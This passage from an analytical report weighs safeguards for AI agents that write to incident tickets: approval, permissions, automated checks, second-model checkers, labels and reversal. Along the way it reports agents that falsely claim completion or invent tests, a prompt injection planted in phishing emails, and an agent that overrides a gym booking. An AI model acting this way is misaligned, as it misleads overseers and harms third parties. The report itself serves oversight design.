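Entries also have to be approved before other users can see them. Other users of the hospitals' records could see unsigned notes, one of which waited 146 days for a signature. A ticket comment marked "awaiting approval" could mislead the next shift in the same way, so a draft that only the approver can see, as in Jira, is safer.

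### The cost of reading every draft

O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that rate, a team whose agents wrote 500 entries a week would need 37.5 hours a week to approve them, roughly one full-time job. Ticket comments are shorter than clinical notes, so approving them might take much less time, but a reviewer who spends only a few seconds on each comment is unlikely to open the graph.

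Live trials of AI-drafted replies to patients have had mixed results. In one trial described in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading messages and no less time replying. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that objective time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations found that drafts could add editing work in some cases, according to C4TBH's *AI drafts for patient portal replies may increase primary care clinician editing*.

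Clinicians at work seem to change drafts more than the physicians in the simulation did. In another trial in Hu and colleagues' review, clinicians used 17.5% of the drafts, and 2.6% with little or no editing. If both figures are shares of all drafts, about one in seven of the drafts they used went out nearly as written. But the trial doesn't show that they caught more errors, because they could ignore a draft and write their own reply, and they may have edited for tone rather than accuracy.

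Review also competes with urgent work. The AWS team's engineers were supposed to turn the agent's suggestions into runbook changes. They made two changes in the study's busiest week, which had 27 tickets, and none in the week before, which had 21. Some quiet weeks also had few changes, so workload is only part of the explanation. D'Antonio and Xie consider 28 changes in 17 weeks a manageable load for eight engineers. Their weekly tables add up to 49 changes, but that is still fewer than three a week on average. Approving every comment an agent makes would take far more of the engineers' attention.

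It therefore makes sense to save approval for entries that could do serious harm. NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), which six government security agencies from five countries wrote, also keeps human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*.

High-impact actions can be hard to recognise in tickets. Restarting a database is obviously high-impact, but "Payments unaffected" looks like an ordinary comment, although in the shop it led to a false notice to customers. A rule based only on the type of action would let the comment through, so the team would also need to consider what the entry is about and who will read it. For example, approval could be compulsory for any statement that customers, payments or safety depend on, and optional for a list of log entries.

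Requiring approval also causes delay. If an agent's comment has to wait until an engineer wakes up, she loses most of the benefit of the agent's speed, though she may form her own view before she reads the draft.

### Narrower permissions

An organisation can also limit what the agent can write. In December 2025, OWASP, a software security non-profit, published a list of the ten main risks of AI agents. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the list is built around "least agency", the principle of giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The six agencies similarly want organisations to introduce agents in stages, begin with low-risk tasks and enforce strict privilege controls, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's (2026) summary of their guidance.

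In a ticketing system, these limits could take several forms:

- **Drafts only.** The agent can write for one person, who decides what to post.
- **Comments without status changes.** The agent can explain that a repair seems to have worked, but it can't take the ticket off the list of open work.
- **Limits by field.** The agent can fill in the affected service but not the priority or the owning team.
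- **Limits by queue.** The agent works on faults in internal web pages but not on payments.
- **Limits on rate.** The agent can make, say, 20 changes an hour, after which it has to stop until somebody looks.

Field limits would have stopped the agent in the shop from setting the priority to medium or assigning the ticket to the database team, though it would still have misread the graph. An engineer would have had to make those choices. She might have opened the right graph first, or she might have copied the agent's suggestion into the fields. Field limits also wouldn't stop an agent from posting a false comment if it is allowed to comment.

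A rate limit works best against repeated mistakes. Suppose an agent misinterprets a new ticket template and starts closing 200 valid tickets an hour as duplicates. With a limit of 20 closures an hour, an engineer who checks once an hour would have 20 tickets to reopen instead of 200. But a large outage also produces many tickets quickly, so the limit may stop a correctly working agent when the team most needs it.

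Narrower permissions are particularly useful against planted instructions, because an agent can't obey an instruction to delete a table if its account lacks the right to. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of phishing emails whose hidden instructions cause an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Planted false facts are harder to contain with permissions, because an agent that can't downgrade software itself can still recommend the downgrade to an engineer who can.

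Most of this advice is about agents that take harmful actions. Microsoft, summarizing the OWASP list, says that agents' failures are rarely bad output and are instead bad outcomes. But a wrong ticket comment is bad output that becomes a bad outcome when somebody believes it. A review that looks only at the agent's own actions would miss this and probably rate a comment-only agent as low risk. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is broader than Microsoft's summary suggests, and includes false signals that cascade through automated pipelines and polished explanations that persuade people to approve harmful actions.

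Narrow permissions take work to set up and maintain. Where a product offers only broad ones, an organisation can put its own small program between the agent and the ticketing system. The program holds the broad login but forwards only comments. The organisation has to maintain this program and protect it, because anyone who takes it over gets the broad access. The team also has to review the agent's limits whenever somebody adds an automation rule.

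Giving the agent its own account makes errors easier to trace but doesn't prevent them. When an agent uses a person's login, the ticket's history may show that person as the author. TechRepublic calls this an attribution gap and warns that attackers can exploit it. If the agent has its own account, its name appears on its entries, an administrator can suspend the account without locking out a colleague, and staff can search for everything the agent wrote. The drawback is one more account to manage.

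### Checking the system before the agent posts or closes

Software can check an agent's claim against the live system before recording it in the ticket. When the agent tries to mark the failed report job as resolved, ordinary code could look for a successful run after the repair and for the new report files. If either is missing, the ticket stays open. This extends the idea of taking a task's status from recorded events by also letting the software refuse a change.

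Such a check stops many false completion reports because it doesn't depend on how convincingly the agent describes its work. It can also stop some fabrications by searching the list of tool calls for any test the agent claims to have run.

Misreadings are harder to catch, and whether a check catches one depends on where it gets its information. Suppose the shop requires a payment test before anyone can post that payments are unaffected. If the software takes the region from the agent's comment, it will test payments in North America, find them working and approve the false statement. If it takes the region from the alarm, it will test payments in Europe and find the failures. So a check should get as few of its inputs as possible from the agent it is checking.

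Checks on the system's current state are less useful for testing claims about causes. Software can confirm that a disk is 92% full, but that doesn't show that a lack of space stopped the report job. The best available test may be to free some space and see whether the job runs, but that changes the live system and may itself need approval. A check also finds only the problems its developers thought of. If it covers five services and finds them all working, nobody may notice that a sixth, the payroll export, is still down. A poor check can also support a false report, as when a health check passed because it had tested the old version of a program.

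Somebody has to write a check for each common type of ticket and update it when the service changes. This is probably worthwhile for a report job that fails every month. When a customer complains that some figures "look odd", a program may have nothing to test, so a person has to confirm the result. A check can also block correct work, for example by keeping a ticket open after the fault is fixed because the monitoring software is down. Engineers will need a way to override the check, but they may start to use it out of habit.

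D'Antonio and Xie used a partial version that takes less work. Their agent's comment template included a "Verification" section, where the agent explained how to confirm that the issue was resolved. The template doesn't force engineers to follow those steps, and a wrong diagnosis might come with the wrong test. But the section gives engineers something specific to do besides accepting the comment, and a team could turn the tests it uses most often into automatic checks.

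### Checks by a second model

Where no simple test exists, a second language model can compare the draft with the evidence. It can check claims that fixed code can't, because it can read the whole ticket, follow the agent's argument and request more data. It seems to work best when it checks one claim at a time.

The main weakness of using a second model to check the agent's work is that both models may make the same mistake. For example, if an agent writes 1,000 entries, 50 of them wrong, and the checker catches 80% of the errors, 10 wrong entries remain.

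Suppose an agent makes 50 wrong entries and a second model that checks its work normally catches 80% of errors. If the checker's mistakes are independent of the agent's, ten wrong entries get through. If 25 of the 50 errors come from something that misleads both models, such as an outdated runbook, the checker misses all 25, plus five of the other 25, so 30 get through. The checker still catches 20 errors, but it misses three times as many as the 80% figure suggests.

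Using a model from a different company as the checker removes some of the shared weaknesses, but not errors from a shared source. Two very different models will both conclude that the password never expires if they read it in the same old runbook. The checker may also anchor on the agent's conclusion. Giving it the original ticket and access to the system, and having it reach its own answer before it sees the draft, can reduce this. That takes longer and costs about as much as a second investigation. For the AWS team, processing an incident cost an average of 1.2 cents, so the price of the extra model calls may matter less than the delay.

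Comparing two independent answers can also cause false alarms, because models can differ without either being wrong. O'Kane and colleagues cite research on AI tools that listened to the same medical consultation and wrote notes. Only 35.8% of the statements were consistent across the tools. Some of the differences were errors, but others could have been reasonable choices about what to include. If a ticketing system called an engineer whenever two models disagreed, she might get so many calls that she stopped taking them seriously. Checking only a few important claims, such as which customers the fault affects, should produce fewer calls.

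The checker can also fail silently when it loses access to the data. The software should then record the entry as unchecked. Otherwise, an entry the checker could not check would look the same as one it found correct.

### Labels and provenance

A useful label gives the entry's author, the source of its data, the period the data covers and the agent's confidence. For the shop, it might read "Ticket agent, North American latency graph, 14:00 to 14:06, medium confidence". A later reader could then see that the graph covers the wrong region and how old the figures are.

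D'Antonio and Xie told their agent to attribute its statements to sources such as logs, the runbook or a past ticket. It could answer customer enquiries only if its confidence was high, and otherwise had to refer the ticket to the engineer on call. Because the confidence level determines whether the agent answers, it can have an effect even if nobody reads it. The rule fails when the agent is confident and wrong.

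Labels help most with outdated information and data from the wrong place. They do little to prevent fabrication if the agent writes them, because an agent that invents a test can also invent a source for it. Software can fill in the author, source and time from the recorded tool calls, but not the confidence, which is the agent's own estimate. A team can test that estimate by checking how often the agent's diagnoses match the engineers' final ones at each confidence level. The label is useful if the agent is right in 95% of "high" cases and 60% of "low" ones, but readers should ignore it if the agent is right about 85% of the time in both.

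A label that says only "written by AI" may not change what people do, as with the footer at Meta. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,455 people rated replies to hypothetical patient messages. Participants preferred the AI-written replies whether or not the researchers disclosed AI's involvement, and disclosure reduced satisfaction only slightly. In a smaller study in the same review, replies labelled as human scored higher for empathy than those labelled as coming from a chatbot. These studies measured opinions of a message, and someone who likes a reply less might still act on it.

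One reason may be that knowing who wrote a comment doesn't help the reader decide what to do. Support staff who learn that an agent wrote "payments unaffected" still have to answer the customer on the phone. "European payments not checked" would be more useful, because they would know what to ask the payments team. People will also probably stop noticing a warning that appears on every comment in the queue.

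Reviewers can miss even a specific, conspicuous mark. In Zhou and colleagues' study, transcriptionists who couldn't make out a word left a blank between question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen of the 217 signed notes still contained these marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that some clinicians don't review their notes thoroughly, or at all. Software could have blocked the signature while a blank remained. Similarly, a ticketing system could block any customer notice based on an entry marked "not checked".

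Labels are easy to produce, but they make comments longer and are easily lost when people summarise the comments. If labels are stored in separate fields, software can copy them into a handover note. Prominent warnings may also lead staff to ignore correct entries, which wastes the agent's work and could delay a repair.

### Reversal after somebody has read the entry

TinyFish, a company that writes about AI agents, quotes the six agencies as advising organisations to plan for agents that behave unexpectedly, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Reversing a wrong entry involves restoring the record, notifying the people who read it and repairing the consequences.

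The record is the easiest thing to restore. At 19:30 the shop's payments team could correct the agent's comment, raise the priority and take over the ticket. They should leave the old text visible, crossed out, with the correction beside it. If they silently replaced "payments unaffected" with "payments down", the manager could not tell why her summary contradicted the ticket, and nobody could later work out why the system had not paged the payments engineers at 14:07. The handover note needs the same correction.

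Changing the ticket doesn't inform people who have already read it or a copy of it. Somebody has to contact the manager and send a second notice to everyone who received the first. A list of who opened the ticket would help, but it would leave out anyone who heard by phone.

The consequences remain even when every reader knows the truth. By 19:30 the payments team has lost more than five hours, and some customers have given up on their orders. The database team can move the backup to its old time, but it can't recover the time it lost that evening. Compensation or an apology may repair some of the damage to customers.

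An agent can also make a change that it can't undo, leaving someone else to deal with it. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes for its user. It removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse this. Even if the gym put the name back, the customer might already have missed the class.

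Restoring the agent's own state is often not enough. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that it would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. Rolling back an agent's memory removes its false belief and lets it start again, but doesn't undo anything it has already sent to others.

Organisations can make reversal easier in advance. The ticketing system can keep old field values and hold customer notices for ten minutes so that staff can stop a mistaken one. The delay is a drawback when customers need urgent information. Giving the agent its own identity and recording the source of each entry also help the team find related errors. If the agent used the wrong region's graph in one ticket, the team can find its other entries based on that graph and correct them before anyone relies on them.

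Reversal depends on somebody noticing the error, which is less likely once the ticket has left the queue. An undo button can also make a team too willing to skip approval, even though it restores only the changed field.

### Safeguards by type of error

The table entries are judgements based on the evidence above, because none of these studies compared the safeguards on the same set of tickets. They assume an ordinary approver with limited time and an agent that can comment, change fields and close tickets unless its permissions prevent it.

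| Safeguard | Misread or invented finding | Outdated or planted claim | Missing information | False completion report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval step | Catches it if the approver compares the draft with the data | Weak if the claim is plausible and the approver has no other source | Weak, because nothing in the draft looks wrong | Catches it if the approver tests the result |
| Narrower permissions | Keep it out of restricted fields but not out of comments | Block forbidden actions but not bad advice to a person | Little effect | Stop the agent from closing the ticket but not from claiming success |
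| Check of the system's state | Strong for specific claims if the check doesn't rely on the agent's inputs | Can disprove a claim about the current state, less often one about causes | Finds only what its developers included | Strong if the work leaves a testable result |
| Second model | Useful for comparing claims with the record | Weak if both models rely on the same source | Can find gaps if it has a list of what the agent should cover | Better with the record of the work than with the final report alone |
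| Label with source and time | Exposes the wrong graph to a reader who knows the right one | Exposes old data but may make a planted source look official | Helps if it states what the agent didn't check | Helps if it separates tested results from assumptions |
| Reversal | Corrects the record but not decisions already made | Also requires correcting the source, or the error will return | Little to undo, so somebody has to do the missing work | Reopens the ticket once somebody notices |

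## The argument for and against granting write access

Safeguards stop some wrong entries, but they take staff time and leave other errors in place. An organisation therefore has to decide whether an agent's entries are worth having at all. The case against granting write access has four premises:

1. Agents make false entries often enough to matter.
2. People and programs act on those entries.
3. Safeguards leave too many of them in place.
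4. The benefits of letting agents write do not make up for the harm.

The argument against write access depends on all four premises, so a defender only has to refute one. The weakest premise varies with the kind of entry, so an organisation could reasonably let an agent assign tickets but not close them.

### Objections to the four premises

One argument against write access is that agents make too many errors. However, most published error rates come from deliberately difficult tests, and engineers write false entries too. An agent that errs less often than the engineers it replaces would improve the record. But its errors may do more harm than the same number of human errors because they tend to repeat, while different engineers will probably make different mistakes. An agent also often comments alongside engineers instead of replacing them, so its errors add to theirs.

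**People and programs act on what agents write in tickets.** Automation rules act on an entry without checking it, and skilled staff can miss an agent's errors too. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 security analysts judge emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Some analysts saw verdicts from Microsoft's agent, and a control group worked without them. The agent's errors misled analysts mainly when it missed a threat. When it wrongly called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw the verdict missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. When it wrongly called an email malicious, they made the same mistake 54% of the time, not significantly more than the control group's 48%.

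One argument against write access is that safeguards miss too many mistakes. An organisation can make its safeguards as strict as it likes. In slides for SREcon, a conference for engineers who keep services running, Papapanagiotou (2025) proposes that agents only read by default, and that any change require a preview, a reason, a link to the ticket and a person's confirmation. But stricter safeguards also reduce the benefit of write access, especially at night, when the agent may have to wait for somebody to wake up.

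*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) proposes that an agent start by suggesting actions and gain authority over each category of incident as its record improves. If its failure rate in a category gets too high, software takes some of that authority away. This works only if somebody or something notices the failures. In the online shop, the payment fault cleared by itself just after the database team acted on the agent's wrong diagnosis, so the agent's record would probably have shown a success.

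The argument for write access is that agents can investigate within minutes and spare people night work, which may be worth a few wrong entries. The argument against it is that the benefits are too small, because an agent that only reads, and reports privately to one engineer, could provide much of the same benefit. An organisation needs to know what write access itself adds before it can choose between these positions.

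### Tane's case for agents as first responders

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that agents should respond to alarms first and page a person only when they can't resolve the problem. He founded a company, Polylane, on this idea, so he has a commercial interest in it.

He argues that teams ignore weak signals, such as an error rate slightly above normal, to save engineers' attention. Until recently only a person could investigate an alarm, which could mean waking an engineer. If an agent can investigate at almost no cost, a team can run many more checks and catch problems earlier. The agent would close false alarms "with reasoning attached", fix what it could, and hand over anything new with the evidence it had gathered.

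Tane would think an agent that only comments on tickets does too little. He complains that a summary still leaves the engineer to do the work, and wants each investigation to end in a proposed code change that she can accept or reject. A person would therefore still approve many repairs, but the agent would close false alarms by itself.

*Claude on call*, an undated account by Anthropic, illustrates the arguments for access based on speed and night work. Anthropic uses its model, Claude, as first responder when the system that builds and tests its code fails. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. One day at 10 p.m., an engineer heard that about 44 tests weren't running, a problem he says would once have taken an hour of work. Claude traced it to a setting that had changed that morning. A colleague reversed the change, and Claude confirmed the repair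 three minutes later.

Anthropic sells the product and gives no error rate, though it admits that Claude isn't always right the first time. In the example, a person made the change. Claude does write to one shared record on its own, a file of lessons from past incidents, and it reads that file at the start of every new investigation. D'Antonio and Xie warn against this kind of loop.

Malik argues that autonomous agents remove the variation in quality that comes from fatigue, inexperience and time pressure. This is a stronger argument for write access at night than during the day, when a rested engineer is available.

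Finally, if an agent may only write drafts, an engineer has to copy them into the tickets. At one minute each, 500 entries a week would take more than eight hours. The engineer may also paste text into the wrong ticket, and the entry usually appears under the engineer's name instead of the agent's. A button that posts approved drafts under the agent's name would solve most of the problem without allowing unsupervised posting.

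Tane suggests sceptics run a two-week trial. A team picks its noisiest alert, gives an agent read access to the monitoring data, and has it post an assessment before any engineer looks. The team then counts how often an engineer concluded anything the agent had not.

The trial is cheap and safe, but it would probably make the agent look more accurate than it is. Engineers who read the agent's assessment first are more likely to agree with it. Noisy alerts are also usually false alarms, so an agent that always answered "nothing is wrong" would usually be right. A fairer trial would have engineers record their own conclusions before reading the agent's, and would include alerts that are often real.

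### Hochstein's reply

Hochstein (2026) replied to Tane a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, treats on-call agents as control automation, meaning software that acts on a system to keep it healthy. He cites Ashby's law, which holds that a controller must become more complex as the range of conditions it handles grows. Agents are complex enough to deal with many different faults, but that complexity also makes their behaviour hard to predict.

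He compares them with the automation involved in the Air France 447 and Boeing 737 MAX crashes. He also cites an OpenAI talk about security incidents in which its agents pursued their goals in ways that no reasonable colleague would.

Hochstein expects agents to fix many incidents successfully. He worries about a difficult incident in which the agent tries to repair the system and makes it worse before anyone calls an engineer. The engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent had changed, perhaps while it was still making changes.

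The two writers disagree mainly about whether an agent will recognise that it is stuck. Tane's plan depends on the agent doing so, but the studies of false completion reports give reason to doubt it will, because agents often claimed success after failing. Ordinary software could reduce the risk by paging a person after the first failed repair, whatever the agent reports.

Hochstein supports his prediction with analogies and doesn't estimate how often such incidents will happen. The aircraft comparison is limited because a company can usually revoke an agent's permissions and pause a service, while a pilot can't pause a flight. His argument applies most directly to agents that change live systems. If an agent can only write in tickets, engineers who arrive late will find the service as the fault left it. But they will probably read the ticket first, and several hours of wrong comments could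 mislead them.

### Measured benefits

The best comparison from live incidents is in *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent that investigates faults in Meta's recommendation and ranking systems. When engineers used it, the time from detecting an incident to stopping its effects was about 52% shorter, and their estimated effort up to that point was about 15% lower. The agent found the exact cause in 45% of scored cases and a useful direction in 60%. An agent may therefore save time even if it is often wrong.

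Nobody assigned the agent to incidents at random, so the difference may partly reflect which teams used it and for which faults. Written procedures may also explain much of the gain, since the reduction was only about 0% to 10% where experts had not prepared procedures for the agent. People benefit from written procedures too. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) cites a report from Google that a good playbook cuts average repair time roughly threefold.

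Meta's agent was also advisory. The surrounding software removed its known tools for changing systems or publishing, and engineers chose the repair. The reduction is therefore evidence for giving agents good data and procedures, not for letting them change systems or records. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that even advice can do harm. A plausible but unsupported answer can delay the repair, whereas an engineer carries on if the agent reports that it found nothing.

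*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with an agent that acted on its own. It took place in August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, with 647 customer service workers. For nearly half of them, the agent handled standard enquiries while they supervised it and took over when necessary. The agent's chats were 16.8% shorter than chats in the control group. Customers came back about the same problem roughly as often, but their ratings were 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Ratings rose by 0.09 points for the chats that the supervising workers still handled themselves, probably because they could give those chats more attention.

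Handovers also went better when workers stepped in earlier on their own judgement than when the software called them in after detecting a customer's frustration. Wang and colleagues matched the agent's chats with similar ones that people had handled alone. Chats that the agent finished by itself, about a third of its total, were 65% shorter. Chats handed over because of frustration were 41% longer, and the share of customers who came back was six percentage points higher. This is a mild version of the late handover that Hochstein fears.

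The AWS runbook study is weaker evidence because it had no control group and gives no repair times from before the agent was introduced. D'Antonio and Xie report a downward trend in repair time, and the engineers praised the agent. But they concede that their metrics "didn't provide inescapably convincing results" that the agent led to more or better runbook updates.

The trend in repair time is doubtful as well. The average for alarm tickets fell from 12.9 days in the third week to 0.7 in the eighth, then rose above eight days toward the end of the second phase. Based on the weekly tables, alarm tickets took an average of 4.2 days in the first phase and 4.7 in the second. Customer tickets also took longer in the second phase, averaging 9.6 days compared with 7.8 in the first.

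Other evaluations measure the agent's work rather than its effect on repairs. *Agentic Observability* (2026) describes an agent at Adobe that diagnoses faulty web content and posts its findings to Slack. The paper reports a 75% reduction in engineers' effort because the agent automates three of four manual steps. This is a reduction in steps, not time, and the remaining step, correcting and republishing the content, could take the longest. In the paper's example, the three automated steps took an engineer 8 to 13 minutes and the agent less than two.

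Javaji and colleagues gave their telecom system's reports an overall score of 4.13 out of 5, but near-perfect scores for clarity and relevance raised that average well above the score for accuracy. They count a report as useful if it identifies the right area of the fault, and about 60% did. They didn't measure whether engineers repaired faults any faster, and they warn that a confident report nobody can verify is often worse than no report.

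The strongest claims for full write access come from Malik, who works on networking at Microsoft Azure. He reports that agents resolved more than 90% of well-understood network incidents without a person. He says fewer than 5% of cases involved a needless repair, and none of those affected customers. But he doesn't say how many incidents there were or how he decided which ones were well understood, so readers can't judge how far the result would apply elsewhere.

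### The error rate of human entries

An agent's error rate has to be compared with that of the people who do the same work. If 5% of its entries are wrong, that is a reason to reject it where people get 2% wrong and a reason to use it where they get 15% wrong. Both rates have to come from the same queue, because an agent that handles password requests will look better than engineers who handle outages, even if it is worse at both tasks.

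If an agent can't write to the ticket when the report job stops at 02:10, the ticket may stay empty until an engineer wakes up. An agent's comment that is right 80% of the time may be better than nothing for that engineer, who can test it, but worse than nothing for support staff who have no way to test it.

Researchers know little about how often people make wrong entries in tickets. In Bono's trial, the analysts working without the agent found 79% of the malicious emails, but only 42% of the emails they flagged were malicious. Those analysts were outside professionals judging a curated set of emails, and they might have done better at their own company, where they would know the usual senders.

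The Taobao data give a rough baseline for "resolved". In 43% of the 680,676 chats in the experiment, the customer contacted the platform again about the same problem within seven days. The AI agent handled fewer than 2% of the chats, so people had handled the chats before nearly all of these repeat contacts. This suggests that people also end many conversations before the problem is over, although 43% isn't the rate of false completions, because a customer may come back just to ask about progress.

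Neither study shows how often engineers record the wrong cause of an incident. Tests of agents on past incidents can't easily show it either, because they usually treat the engineers' conclusion as correct, as Javaji and colleagues did. If an engineer blamed the wrong component and the agent named the right one, the agent would lose marks.

An organisation can measure its own baseline by having an experienced engineer check a random sample of closed tickets without knowing who wrote each entry. A small sample will reveal only large differences. If 8 of 200 human entries and 12 of 200 agent entries are wrong, the gap could easily be due to chance. The engineer should also record the kind of error, to show whether the agent keeps making the same mistake.

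### Password resets, outages and security alerts

Suppose an agent assigns password reset requests to the team that handles them. It will sometimes send that team a ticket about a broken laptop or a billing question. The premise that safeguards leave too many errors in place is weak here, because the team sees at once that the ticket isn't theirs and sends it on. The mistake causes a short delay, and nobody has to remember to check the agent's work.

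This covers only ticket routing. An agent that also resets passwords could give an impostor access to an account. Routing can also hide an outage. If the login service fails and 50 people report that they can't log in, the agent may route the reports as 50 separate password requests, and nobody investigates the service. A simple alarm on the number of requests per hour would catch this.

When agents post a probable cause during an outage, they often name the wrong one, and no automatic check can reliably tell a true cause from a plausible one. But an engineer who has the data open can test the suggested cause within minutes, before acting on it. The premise that people act on false entries is therefore weakest when only the engineers working on the fault can see the agent's comment, and when the comment includes a test that is safe to run.

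All four premises are much stronger if support staff and managers, who can't test the agent's theory, can also read its comment. Meta's results suggest that an organisation would lose little by showing the theory only to the responders until one of them has confirmed it.

Microsoft's phishing agent closes reports it classifies as harmless, so analysts read only the ones it flags. Bono recommends this arrangement. On his sample of real emails, where the agent made no mistakes, analysts using it found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group.

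Microsoft's internal measurements suggest that the agent is less accurate in general. It finds about 80% of malicious emails, and about 80% of its alarms are correct, according to those measurements. The table applies the trial's results to that accuracy, assuming that 12% of reported emails are malicious, as in his sample.

| Arrangement | Reports analysts read, out of 1,000 | Malicious emails missed, out of 100 |
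|---|---|---|
| Analysts work without the agent | 1,000 | 21 |
| Analysts read everything and see the agent's verdicts | 1,000 | 19 |
| The agent closes reports it judges harmless | About 120 | 30 |

In the last row, the agent wrongly closes 20 of the 100 malicious emails and analysts wrongly clear about ten more. Bono found no statistically significant difference between the share of malicious emails found under this arrangement and the share found by unaided analysts. The trial may have been too small to detect a real difference, so this result doesn't show that the two are equally safe.

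The premise that the benefits don't make up for the harm is the most open to challenge. A team that would otherwise leave most reports unread will catch far more threats with the agent, even if the agent closes some reports by mistake. For a team that already reads every report, the agent saves nearly 90% of the reading but may let more attacks through. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the analysts do with the time saved and how much damage one missed email could cause.

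Bono argues that having analysts review the closed reports would add little, because analysts tend to agree with the agent. However, analysts who saw the agent's false "harmless" verdicts still caught 54% of those emails, and the control group, who saw no verdict, caught 83%. A team could therefore let the agent close reports and have analysts judge a random sample without seeing its verdicts. Checking one closed report in ten would add about 88 emails to the 120 that analysts already read.
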